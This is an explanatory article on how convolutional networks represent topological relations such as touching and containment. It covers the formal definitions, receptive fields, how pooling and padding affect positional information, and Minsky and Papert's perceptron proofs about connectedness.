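# Topological relations in deep networks, and what sampling-based explanations do to them

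## Topological relations, convolutional networks and attribution in brief

A topological relation is a relation between two regions that survives any stretching or bending of the surface they lie on. Examples are one region lying inside another, touching it or overlapping it. People see these relations in a picture without effort, but they have been an open problem for artificial neural networks for more than fifty years. Minsky and Papert pointed to the difficulty in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) tested modern networks on it. The usual methods for explaining a network's output may not report these relations correctly either, since many of those methods hide parts of the image.

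Both questions need some vocabulary from geometry and machine learning. A drawing of a black ring on a white page, with a black dot in the middle of the ring, is enough to introduce most of it.

### Topological, metric and directional relations

If a ring with a dot inside it is drawn on a rubber sheet, stretching the sheet can turn the ring into an egg or a star and move the dot towards one side, but the dot stays inside. Mathematicians call this kind of deformation a homeomorphism, a continuous map whose inverse is also continuous. *Topological Relationships* (Clementini, 2025) describes it informally as objects changing shape as if they were elastic, with no tearing and no gluing. A relation between two objects is topological if every such deformation preserves it.

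Resizing a drawing changes the distances in it. If the dot lies 12 pixels from the ring, the gap is 24 pixels in a drawing twice the size. Relations that depend on measured distance or size are called metric, and they often hold by degrees. For instance, *Approximation of dilation-based spatial relations to add structural constraints in neural networks* (Riva, Gori and colleagues, 2021) defines "close to" by growing a reference object outwards by a set number of pixels and measuring what share of the target object falls within the grown area. As the dot moves towards the ring, that share rises gradually, while the topological relation between dot and ink stays the same until they touch.

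Directional relations such as "left of" are different again because they need a frame of reference in addition to the two objects, as Cohn and Renz (2008) point out in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*. If a reader turns the page upside down, a dot that was left of a ring is now on its right.

### Exact definitions

The most widely used exact definition of the topological relations comes from geographic databases, which are used to answer questions like "which US states border New Mexico?" Every region splits the plane into its interior (the region without its edge), its boundary (the edge) and its exterior (everything else). For two regions A and B, the nine-intersection model records in a 3 × 3 matrix whether each of A's three parts shares any point with each of B's. The dimensionally extended nine-intersection model (DE-9IM) also records the dimension of each intersection: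 F if it is empty, 0 if it consists of isolated points, 1 if it includes a line but no area, and 2 if it includes an area.

Each of the last three columns below holds one matrix. The entries in a row give the intersections with B's interior, boundary and exterior, in that order.

| | A and B disjoint | A touches B along an edge | A contains B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's interior | F F 2 | F F 2 | 2 1 2 |
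| A's boundary | F F 1 | F 1 1 | F F 1 |
| A's exterior | 2 1 2 | 2 1 2 | F F 2 |

"Disjoint" and "touches" differ only in the central entry, where boundary meets boundary. If the two regions meet at a single point, that entry is 0, and the matrix read row by row gives the string FF2F01212. Clementini uses this string to pick out US states that meet only at a corner. The "contains" matrix describes a large disc A with a small disc B well inside it. Nothing of B reaches A's exterior, hence the two F's in the bottom row. (The database standards use "contains" a little more loosely. They let B touch A's edge from within, which turns the central F into a 0 or a 1.)

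Nine yes-or-no answers allow 512 different matrices, but according to Cohn and Renz, only eight describe possible relations between one-piece planar regions without holes. Clementini counts twelve when dimensions are also recorded. The extra four come from relations in which boundaries can meet either at points or along a line.

Logicians reached the same eight relations by another route. The Region Connection Calculus starts from a single undefined relation, "x is connected to y", and builds the others out of it. Region x is part of y if everything connected to x is also connected to y. Two regions overlap if they have a part in common. A part of y is tangential, meaning that it reaches y's edge, if some third region touches both of them from outside. The version with eight relations goes by the name RCC-8:

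| Short name | Full name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DC | disconnected | x and y have no point in common |
| EC | externally connected | they touch but do not overlap |
| PO | partially overlapping | they overlap, and neither is part of the other |
| EQ | equal | they are the same region |
| TPP | tangential proper part | x lies in y and reaches its edge |
| NTPP | non-tangential proper part | x lies in y, clear of its edge |
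| TPPi | inverse of TPP | y lies in x and reaches its edge |
| NTPPi | inverse of NTPP | y lies in x, clear of its edge |

Clementini and Cohn (2024) note in *Extension of RCC\*-9 to Complex and Three-Dimensional Features and Its Reasoning System* that these match the eight nine-intersection relations one to one for simple regions in two dimensions.

### What the dot is inside of

DE-9IM does not distinguish a dot in the middle of the ring from a dot far outside it. Suppose A is the ring, meaning the band of ink, and B is the dot. All the white paper belongs to the ring's exterior, including the part in the middle, so a dot there gives the matrix FF2FF1212, which is "disjoint". The matrix is the same if the dot is in the corner of the page.

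The dot is inside the area that the ring encloses. If A is the filled disc (the ink plus the white in the middle), the matrix becomes 212FF1FF2, which is "contains". Both answers are correct because they are about different regions. Enclosure is topological, because no stretching of the whole sheet gets the dot out of the ring, but the two-region matrix has no entry for it.

This gap in the formal models is well known. Egenhofer and Vasardani (2007) write in *Spatial Reasoning with a Hole* that the nine-intersection model excludes regions with holes, and that RCC-8 does not distinguish them from regions without holes. They derive 23 possible relations between a region without holes and a region with one hole, compared with eight between two regions without holes. The added detail allows stronger inferences. If we know only that the dot and a square are both disjoint from the ring, we can't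 infer how the dot and the square relate. If we also know that the dot is in the hole and the square is outside the ring, they must be disjoint. Egenhofer and Vasardani checked all 529 pairings of their 23 relations, and 266 gave a more detailed conclusion than the hole-free relations do. In 27, the hole-free relations left every relation possible and the new ones left only one, as with the dot and the square. Cohn and Renz describe another solution, which treats each hole as a separate region and classifies its relations too.

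"Containment" will therefore mean that one thing lies within the area another covers or encloses. For the ring and the dot, the relevant area is the one the ring encloses.

### Neighbours on a pixel grid

The definitions so far assume a continuous plane. A digital image is a grid, so we must choose which pixels count as adjacent. A pixel's 4-neighbours are the ones above, below, left and right of it. Its 8-neighbours also include the four diagonal ones. A set of pixels is connected if a path of steps between neighbours joins every two pixels in the set without leaving it.

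The choice has odd consequences. Take the smallest possible ring, four ink pixels (#) around one white pixel (o), in the middle of a large white page:

```
. # .
# o #
. # .
```

If ink and white pixels both connect through 8-neighbours, the four ink pixels form a closed loop, but the loop has no inside because the white centre connects diagonally to the white corners, and through them to the rest of the page. If both connect only through 4-neighbours, the four ink pixels are disconnected from each other, yet the white centre is still cut off from the rest of the page.

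This is called the connectivity paradox. In *Jordan-Segmentable Masks*, De Benedictis, Altavilla and Del Buono (2026) describe the standard solution, which is to use 4-neighbours for ink and 8-neighbours for background, or the reverse. Azriel Rosenfeld proved that, under this convention, a simple closed curve of pixels splits the rest of the grid into exactly two connected pieces, provided the curve is long enough to have an inside. This is the digital form of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The convention suits black-and-white images, but the conference paper *Multicolor well-composed pictures* (1995) warns that it does not extend straightforwardly to pictures with many colours, such as photographs.

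Insideness on a grid is also a global property. Erasing one pixel on the far side of a thin ring means the dot is no longer inside, although nothing near the dot has changed. There are too many cases to memorise. Villalobos and colleagues put the number of closed curves on a 32 × 32 grid at more than 10<sup>47</sup>.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, by contrast, consist mostly of local operations. They take in an image as a grid of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small blocks of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under a filter by the corresponding weights, nine of each for a 3 × 3 filter, and adds up the products. Many networks then set negative sums to zero. The filter's weights are the same at every position, and the resulting grid of responses is called a feature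 map. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right responds strongly wherever the image goes from dark to light from left to right. On the ring, this happens at the inner edge of the left side and the outer edge of the right side.

A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and each filter in the next layer works on all of these maps. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples.

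Each response in a feature map comes from one unit, and the unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it. The receptive field is a 3 × 3 patch after one 3 × 3 layer and 5 × 5 after two, and each further layer adds two pixels to its width. It therefore takes 20 layers before one unit can depend on the whole of a ring 41 pixels across. One way to make the receptive field grow faster is dilated convolution, which spaces a filter's weights apart without adding more weights.

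Pooling is a common operation that replaces a block of neighbouring responses with one number, such as their maximum or average. Pooling over 2 × 2 blocks halves the width and height of the feature map. Each step on the new grid then corresponds to two pixels in the image, so a 3 × 3 filter that follows one 3 × 3 convolution and one such pooling step has a receptive field 8 pixels wide, instead of 5 without the pooling. Pooling discards the exact position of a response within its block.

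The final layers are the last convolutional layer and everything after it, up to the output scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used network for classifying photographs, the last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells from an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The network averages each map to one number and computes a score for every class from those averages. A segmentation network ends differently, with a label for every pixel. Villalobos and colleagues trained networks of this type to mark pixels as inside or outside a curve.

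### Three strengths of "represents"

The claim that a network represents the fact that the dot is inside the ring can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the relation is **decodable**. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activity while leaving the network unchanged. If the probe can sort pictures with the dot inside from pictures with the dot outside, that activity contains the information in some form. But a powerful enough probe could also work out the relation from the raw pixels, so a large probe's success may reflect the probe's own computation rather than the network's.

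A relation is **used** if the network's output depends on it. A relation can be decodable without being used. For example, suppose a network is trained only to name the colour of the ring. Its early feature maps keep the layout of the picture, so a probe may well be able to decode the dot's position from them. But moving the dot out of the ring doesn't change the network's answer. Showing that a relation is used requires changing it in the image, or changing the internal activity that carries it, while keeping everything else as fixed as possible, and checking whether the output changes.

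The strongest meaning is **general**: the network gets the relation right for shapes unlike those it trained on. Villalobos and colleagues found networks that fell short of this. Several came very close to 100% accuracy on new curves from the family they had trained on, so their output did track which side of the curve a pixel was on. But networks trained in the standard way failed on curves from a different family, because they had picked up features particular to the training curves.

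These networks may never have used insideness, only a feature that correlated with it. If that feature always agrees with insideness on the training family of curves, a network's outputs on test curves from that family will look the same whichever it used. Telling the two apart requires curves with new shapes.

### Attribution maps

An attribution explains an output by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution. For an image, the numbers form a map of the same shape as the picture, usually displayed as a heatmap. Some methods work backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. Other methods, including LIME and SHAP, hide patches of the image and record how the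 output changes. Both kinds of method assign numbers to individual places in the image, so they cannot show a relation between places. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with teapots and vases. Both can have a spout and a handle, and the classes may differ in how these parts are arranged, which a heatmap cannot express. The paper's own method, CoReX, adds written rules. The same problem arises with the ring and the dot. One network might respond to the dot being inside the ring, and another to a ring and a dot both being somewhere in the picture. For the original drawing, both could produce a heatmap with a bright ring and a bright dot.

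## How convolution carries adjacency and distance, and how pooling loses them

A network that responds only when a dot is inside a ring has to combine the positions of the dot and the ring at some layer. Convolutional layers can do this for features that lie close together, because neighbouring cells of a feature map represent neighbouring places in the image. If the image moves three pixels to the right, the first layer's responses move three cells to the right, a property called translation equivariance. Pooling and the image border both weaken this property.

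### Offsets in a second-layer filter

Suppose one first-layer filter detects a feature A and another detects a feature B. Each of their feature maps has a 1 where the feature is present and a 0 everywhere else. A filter in the second layer has a separate 3 × 3 block of weights for each map, and these weights detect "A directly left of B":

```
on the A map     on the B map
  0  0  0          0  0  0
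  1  0  0          0  1  0
  0  0  0          0  0  0
```

The network adds up the products from both blocks, adds a constant called the bias (here −1), and sets negative sums to zero. At the cell where B is, the filter gives these responses:

| Arrangement | From the A map | From the B map | Bias | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly left of B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A directly right of B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
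| A two cells left of B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B without A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If A is present without B, the cell to the right of A gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the filter doesn't respond there either. The filter distinguishes these cases because each weight applies at a fixed offset from the filter's centre. Moving the 1 in the A block to the right-hand column makes the filter detect "A directly right of B" instead.

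A filter encodes distance the same way. If A's weight is in the left column and B's is in the right column, the filter responds when A is exactly two cells left of B. A filter for "A anywhere to the left of B" needs a positive weight at every offset it should cover, and a 3 × 3 filter has room for very few. Because the encoding is metric, a filter tuned to one offset also stops responding when the drawing changes size.

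A single filter can detect adjacency in any direction. Let A and B now be two regions that do not overlap, each marked with 1s on its own map. The filter has a 1 in the four cells of the A block above, below, left and right of the centre, a 4 at the centre of the B block, and a bias of −4. At a cell of B, the response is the number of A cells among its 4-neighbours. At a cell outside B, the response is zero, because the A neighbours contribute at most 4, which the bias cancels. The two regions therefore touch exactly when the response is positive somewhere, whatever their shapes. So one convolutional layer followed by a maximum over the whole map computes this topological relation exactly, provided that earlier layers have marked the regions cleanly.

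Real feature maps contain graded values, so an unusually strong A response of 2 would activate the first filter even if B were absent. Trained filters also combine many maps, so a relation rarely has a dedicated filter.

Experiments suggest that trained networks depend on how neighbouring patches are arranged. Ghosh and Gupta (2019), in *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness*, cut small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects into blocks 6 or 8 pixels wide and swapped random pairs of blocks, up to 30 times per image. They then trained networks of different depths on the scrambled images. The first few convolutional layers still reduced the error, since each block was intact. Beyond a certain depth, extra layers stopped helping, and on heavily scrambled images they often increased the error.

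### The reach of a single unit

No unit can detect a relation that extends beyond its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of that field for a network whose layers form a single chain:

r = 1 + Σ<sub>l</sub> (k<sub>l</sub> − 1) × s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>l−1</sub>

Here k<sub>l</sub> is the kernel size of layer l, meaning the width of its filter or pooling block, and s<sub>l</sub> is its stride, the number of cells the filter or block moves between one response and the next. A layer with kernel size k takes in k − 1 more cells than a single cell would. Each of those cells stands for as many pixels as the product of all the earlier strides. For a small network with three convolutions and two pooling layers, the sum goes like this:

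| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

Three more layers of the same pattern (pooling, convolution, pooling) bring the field to 46 pixels. Eight layers are therefore enough to cover a ring 41 pixels across, whereas 3 × 3 convolutions alone need 20. But neighbouring cells are then 16 pixels apart, so the resolution is lower. Dilated convolution widens the field without this loss, because a k × k filter with its weights α cells apart is α(k − 1) + 1 cells wide at the same stride.

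In large networks, the receptive field covers most or all of the picture. The usual input is 224 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues' formula gives a field 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, a photograph classifier from 2014, and their software gives 483 for ResNet-50. In both networks, neighbouring cells of the last map are 32 input pixels apart.

These widths overstate the area a unit responds to in practice, because pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at its edge. If every filter averages three neighbouring cells, a pixel's influence spreads like a random walk. After 16 such layers the field is 33 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only about 3.3 pixels. Quadrupling the number of layers only doubles the standard deviation.

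Image generators can draw objects with the wrong number of parts when their reach is too short. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Each pixel's update depended on a wide area in the early steps, but on an area less than about 5 pixels across in the late steps. The networks, trained on pictures of clothes, sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the short reach, because parts of the image more than a few pixels apart develop into a leg or an arm independently of how many there already are. Their mathematical model, which has the same limit, produced the same extra limbs from the same starting noise.

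### What pooling discards

For example, max pooling can divide a row of four cells into two blocks, cells 1 and 2 and cells 3 and 4, and keep only the maximum of each. The last column shows a third map, C, which holds the output of the filter for "A directly left of B".

| Arrangement | A map | B map | A pooled | B pooled | C pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A touches B, across two blocks | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
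| One empty cell between A and B | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 |
| A touches B, within one block | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| B touches A, order reversed | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 |

In the first two rows, the pooled A and B maps are identical, so no later layer can recover from them whether the features touched. The last two rows differ only in which feature is on the left, and pooling erases that difference too. Average pooling would lose the same information, since it would only replace each 1 with ½. Map C distinguishes the rows in each pair because the filter encoded the arrangement as a feature before pooling. Pooling preserves which features are present and roughly where, so a relation between neighbours survives only if an earlier channel (one of the network's feature maps) already represents it.

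Pooling can also lose connectedness and containment. Erasing one pixel from the straight top side of a ring one pixel thick opens the ring. But the 2 × 2 block that contains the erased pixel still has another ink pixel in it, so max pooling gives the same map for the broken ring as for the whole one.

The first and third rows of the table show a further problem. They contain the same touching pair, one cell further left in the third row, yet the pooled patterns differ. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) proves the general rule for convolutions: a layer with stride s is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Later filters must therefore learn several versions of one arrangement, one for each way it can fall across the blocks. Engineers describe this as aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely, and *Translation-Equivariance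 of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an established fault of most convolutional networks. The effect on the output can be large. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, shifted small photographs by up to 8 pixels in each direction, and a standard network with 18 layers kept its answer only 70.1% of the time. (The photographs, from a set with 100 classes, are 32 pixels wide, so these are big shifts.)

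Global average pooling, the step before the output in ResNet-50, loses the most information about position. If A is in one cell of a 4 × 4 map and B is in the cell to its right, the A map and the B map each have an average of 1/16. Swapping the two features leaves both averages unchanged, so no choice of final weights on these averages can separate the two pictures. If map C is also among the channels, its average is 1/16 for the first picture and 0 for the second, so a single weight on it can separate them.

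A network can avoid this loss by using fully connected final layers, which give every cell of the last map its own weights. But what such a layer learns about a shape in one corner does not carry over to another corner. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise in which students remove the global pooling from a small classifier and check whether it still recognises shapes in positions that were absent from training.

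### Pooling that networks learn

A network can also lose positions through its filters. If all nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter are equal, the filter computes a local average, as average pooling does. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023) looked for this averaging in trained networks. They call it spatial pooling and distinguish it from channel pooling, in which a layer adds channels whose filters are transformed copies of each other. For instance, if one filter detects an edge and another detects the same edge rotated by ten degrees, their sum changes little when the picture rotates slightly.

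Tomasini and colleagues measured how much a layer's activity changes when a smooth random deformation slightly shifts an image's pixels, relative to how much the activity differs between two unrelated images. They repeated the measurement with random noise of equal size instead of the deformation, and divided the first result by the second. This ratio fell from layer to layer in trained networks, but not in untrained ones. Networks with a lower ratio at the output also tended to make fewer errors.

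To find out which kind of pooling was responsible, they randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers without changing the weights inside each filter. This destroys channel pooling but not spatial pooling. If the networks had used only spatial pooling, the rewiring would have made no difference. If they had used only channel pooling, the ratio would have stopped falling with depth. The result was in between, so the networks were doing both. The way the filters changed during training was consistent with this. In an 11-layer VGG network trained on small photographs, the filters of layers 2 to 6 became smoother, closer to plain averages, while those of layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. In the version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first.

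They then built a task that depended only on distance. Each input was blank apart from two active pixels, and the network had to decide whether they were closer together than a set distance. In the simplest version, the input was a row of 32 pixels and the threshold was 11, with a gap of 4 between the near and far distances. The trained networks made no errors on new examples. Training made the first-layer filters almost flat, with the three weights of the average filter going from 0.013, 0.002 and −0.007 to 0.293, 0.261 and 0.293.

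Flat filters solve this task because they add up whatever lies within a window. If the window is about as wide as the threshold, a total of two active pixels means "near" and a total of one means "far". So pooling can compute a metric relation as well as destroy one. But it keeps only very coarse information, since two pixels that touch and two pixels with a gap between them both count as "near". The paper's theory predicts that sensitivity to small displacements falls as 1/A² in networks with stride 1 and as 1/A in networks whose stride equals their filter size, where A is the width over which one pixel's influence has spread. The measurements followed both predictions in most layers.

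A detector of topological relations should ignore smooth deformations, since the relations survive them, and averaging helps it do so. But averaging shrinks every fine difference, including the ones that change the topology. For example, a one-pixel cut that breaks a long thin line in two lowers the response at that point by a third after one layer of three-cell averaging, and by about 15% after ten.

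Training a network to estimate position instead of category may change its internal activity less than one would expect. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained some networks to estimate quantities such as an object's position and pose, and others to name its category. The two groups' internal activity was very similar, particularly in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that a classifier still retains much of the spatial detail halfway through, although it is only indirect evidence.

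### A plain network trained to name relations

Training rewards a network for keeping a spatial relation when that relation is part of the required answer. Swingler and Bath (2020), in *Learning Spatial Relations with a Standard Convolutional Neural Network*, tested this with small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They pasted two pictures, each 28 × 28 pixels, onto a 56 × 56 canvas without overlap. The network had three convolutional layers with max pooling, followed by fully connected layers. It had to name both objects and say whether the first was left of, above, below left of or below right of the second. (Swapping the two names covers the opposite directions.) These relations are all directional, so the experiment does not test touching or containment.

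The network got 93% right on the training images and 83% on test images made from new pictures. In a second experiment, the canvas held three objects, and the network received the names of two of them as an extra input and had to choose among eight directions. It got 94% right on the training images and 86% on the test images.

Swingler and Bath also left images of bags with trousers out of the training set. They report that both networks labelled such images correctly, but they give only an example from each experiment and no separate accuracy. The networks had seen bags and trousers in other pairings, so this tests only new combinations of familiar shapes. New objects appear to be harder. Haldekar and Ganesan (2017), in *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, read relations from a late layer of a network trained on photographs, and accuracy dropped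 from 100% in training to 69% on synthetic pictures with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

Accuracy dropped when Swingler and Bath used smaller filters in the last convolutional layer. They suspect that this layer, with its large filters, learns the relative positions, which would be offset coding over a long range. But in their design, the network could also use each object's position on the canvas. Two tiles 28 pixels wide fit side by side on a 56-pixel canvas only if one fills the left half and the other fills the right half. The same is true vertically. Two tiles that do not overlap must be separated in at least one of these directions, so along that axis the position of each object on the canvas gives the answer. The fully connected layers have separate weights for every cell and could learn "trousers in the left half" without comparing the trousers with the bag.

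### Absolute position from the image border

Removing the fully connected layers does not entirely rule out that shortcut. A 3 × 3 filter centred on a border cell sticks out beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing cells with zeros. This is called zero padding, and it keeps the feature map the same size as its input. It also marks the border. Take a uniform row of seven 1s and a filter that adds up three neighbouring cells:

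| | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| After two layers | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 |
| After three layers | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers the value in each cell gives that cell's distance from the nearest end. If the filters have unequal weights, the values can also differ between the two ends.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this signal in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze the networks and trained a probe, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, to output a map that brightens steadily from one side of the image to the other. The correlation between the probe's output and the correct map was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. The same probe applied directly to the pixels scored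 0.01, so the position information came from the networks rather than the probe. On black images the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.99. Position was also easier to read from deeper layers of VGG-16, with the correlation rising from 0.10 in the first block of layers to 0.66 in the fifth.

Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Part of that drop may come from running the network without the padding it was trained with. But adding a border of zeros to the raw-pixel probe raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, and a border twice as wide raised it to 0.40, which supports padding as the source.

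Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found a second way that the border can reveal position. A filter whose only non-zero weight is in its bottom right corner produces its response one cell up and to the left of the feature it responds to. If the feature is in the top left corner of the image, the response would fall outside the map, so the network never computes it and the maximum over the whole map is 0. If the feature is in the bottom right corner, the response falls inside the map and the maximum is 1. In their experiments, a network with one convolutional layer and global max pooling learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right.

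The effect reaches far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the test with wider and wider black margins around the picture, and an 18-layer ResNet could still distinguish the two positions at 128 pixels from the border. That is farther than any pixel in a 224-pixel-wide image can be from its nearest border, which is at most 112 pixels away.

The two groups disagree about networks without padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), concludes that networks cannot encode position without padding, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert rank unpadded convolution as the most prone to exploiting it. Both may be right about what they measured. Without padding, a uniform image gives the same value in every cell, so a probe cannot recover position. But the filters still pass over pixels near the border fewer times than other pixels, and a network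 can exploit the missing responses if objects lie close to the edge.

Recent work has found the same signal in other kinds of network. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) describes position information that starts at the borders of an image generator's feature maps, spreads inwards through the layers and fades towards the centre. When Kamb and Ganguli replaced the zeros with circular padding, which fills the missing cells from the opposite side of the image, generators trained on handwritten digits produced images that looked more like texture and less like separate digits. In a model of the visual cortex, *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) traced a group of similarly responding units to padding. The group vanished from the analysis when the researchers sampled units only from the centre of each map. *Some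 Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports that removing an explicit direction code from a drone-navigation network barely hurt it, because zero padding already supplied the position.

Information about absolute position can survive even global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam and colleagues placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The last convolutional layer had one channel per grid cell, and the average of each channel served as the score for that cell. Accuracy was 100% on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. A version that shuffled the channels after the averaging reached only 79%, 38% and 21%, so position was encoded in which channel was active. In the example with A and B, the averages were identical because neither channel depended on position. If one channel means "A in the left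 half" and another "B in the right half", their averages carry some information about the order of A and B.

That is a poor substitute for the relation, as another experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert shows. They trained a four-layer network with global max pooling to tell whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and the other pairs were always near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and a second reversed it. Random guessing would score 50% on either test set.

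| Treatment of the border | Same heights as in training | Heights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution removes the cue by adding a border of zeros wide enough for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel. The network with full convolution learned the relation fairly well, so convolution can carry information about left and right through to a global pooling layer. A nearly identical network with ordinary zero padding learned the height of the squares instead. Judged on the first test set alone, the two networks that relied on height would have seemed best at telling left from right.

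## Which topological properties can be counted from local patches

A small filter can detect that two regions touch at the cell where they meet, but no single cell shows whether a figure is connected or whether one region contains another. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) found that a machine that adds up evidence from limited parts of an image can recognise only those topological properties determined by the number of pieces in a figure minus the number of holes.

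### Perceptrons, order and diameter

A perceptron, in their sense, applies a set of tests to a black-and-white image. Each test depends on some of the pixels and gives 1 or 0. The machine multiplies every result by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold:

Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(X) > θ

Here X is the figure (the set of ink pixels), φ<sub>i</sub> is a test, a<sub>i</sub> is its weight and θ is the threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised machines of this kind in the late 1950s, with a rule for learning the weights from examples. Minsky and Papert's limits hold for every set of weights, so no learning rule can overcome them.

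Unless the tests are restricted, the scheme is trivial, because a single test could use the whole image and give the answer by itself. In a **diameter-limited** perceptron, each test uses only pixels within a patch of a fixed diameter. A different restriction limits how many pixels each test may use but lets them lie anywhere. The **order** of a property is the smallest k for which some perceptron recognises the property using tests of at most k pixels each.

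Convexity has order at most 3, however large the grid, because a perceptron can check it with tests that each use three pixels. A figure is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For each pair of pixels, the perceptron tests whether both are ink while the pixel halfway between them is white. If no pair meets this condition, the figure is convex.

### Four drawings that defeat small patches

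Connectedness is much harder. For diameter-limited machines, the proof needs only four drawings. Each has three long bars, one join at the left end and one join at the right end:

```
    1             2             3             4
#########     #########     #########     #########
#.......#     ........#     #........     .........
#########     #########     #########     #########
.........     #........     ........#     #.......#
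#########     #########     #########     #########
```

Let S be the weighted sum for drawing 1. Moving the left join from the upper gap to the lower gap changes the sum by *l*, and moving the right join changes it by *r*. If no patch is wide enough to contain both ends, each change is the same whatever the other end looks like.

| Drawing | Left join | Right join | Weighted sum | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
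| 1 | upper | upper | S | no |
| 2 | lower | upper | S + *l* | yes |
| 3 | upper | lower | S + *r* | yes |
| 4 | lower | lower | S + *l* + *r* | no |

For the machine to classify the first three drawings correctly, S must be at or below the threshold and both S + *l* and S + *r* must be above it, so *l* and *r* are both positive. S + *l* + *r* is then even further above the threshold, and the machine wrongly classifies drawing 4 as connected. Larger patches don't help, because the bars can always be made longer.

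### Distant pixels in one test

A machine whose tests can combine distant pixels could classify these four drawings correctly, because a test with one pixel at each end could detect "joined at lower left and upper right" directly. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), which preceded the book, used another set of figures to show that connectedness has no bounded order, meaning that the number of pixels required per test keeps growing with the grid.

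For example, suppose four horizontal bars are separated by three gaps, each a single row of four cells, and some of these cells contain ink. The figure is connected exactly when every gap has at least one cell with ink.

Suppose that tests of at most two pixels were enough. Shuffling the cells within a gap, or swapping two gaps, never changes whether the figure is connected. The weights must therefore still work after any such shuffle. Adding up all the shuffled versions gives a machine that treats every gap cell alike, so its sum depends on only three counts:

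| Ink pixels in the three gaps | Total | Pairs in the same gap | Pairs in different gaps | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | yes |
| 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | no |

The counts are identical and the correct answers differ, so no such machine exists.

The general proof uses m gaps of 4m² cells each. After the same averaging, tests of at most k pixels give a sum that is a polynomial of degree at most k in x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>m</sub>, the numbers of ink pixels in the gaps. Suppose x<sub>i</sub> = (t − (2i − 1))², where t runs through the integers from 0 to 2m. When t is even, no x<sub>i</sub> is zero, so the figure is connected and the sum must be above the threshold. When t is odd, one x<sub>i</sub> is zero, so the figure is disconnected and the sum must not be above the threshold. The polynomial has degree at most 2k in t and crosses the threshold 2m times, so k is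 at least m.

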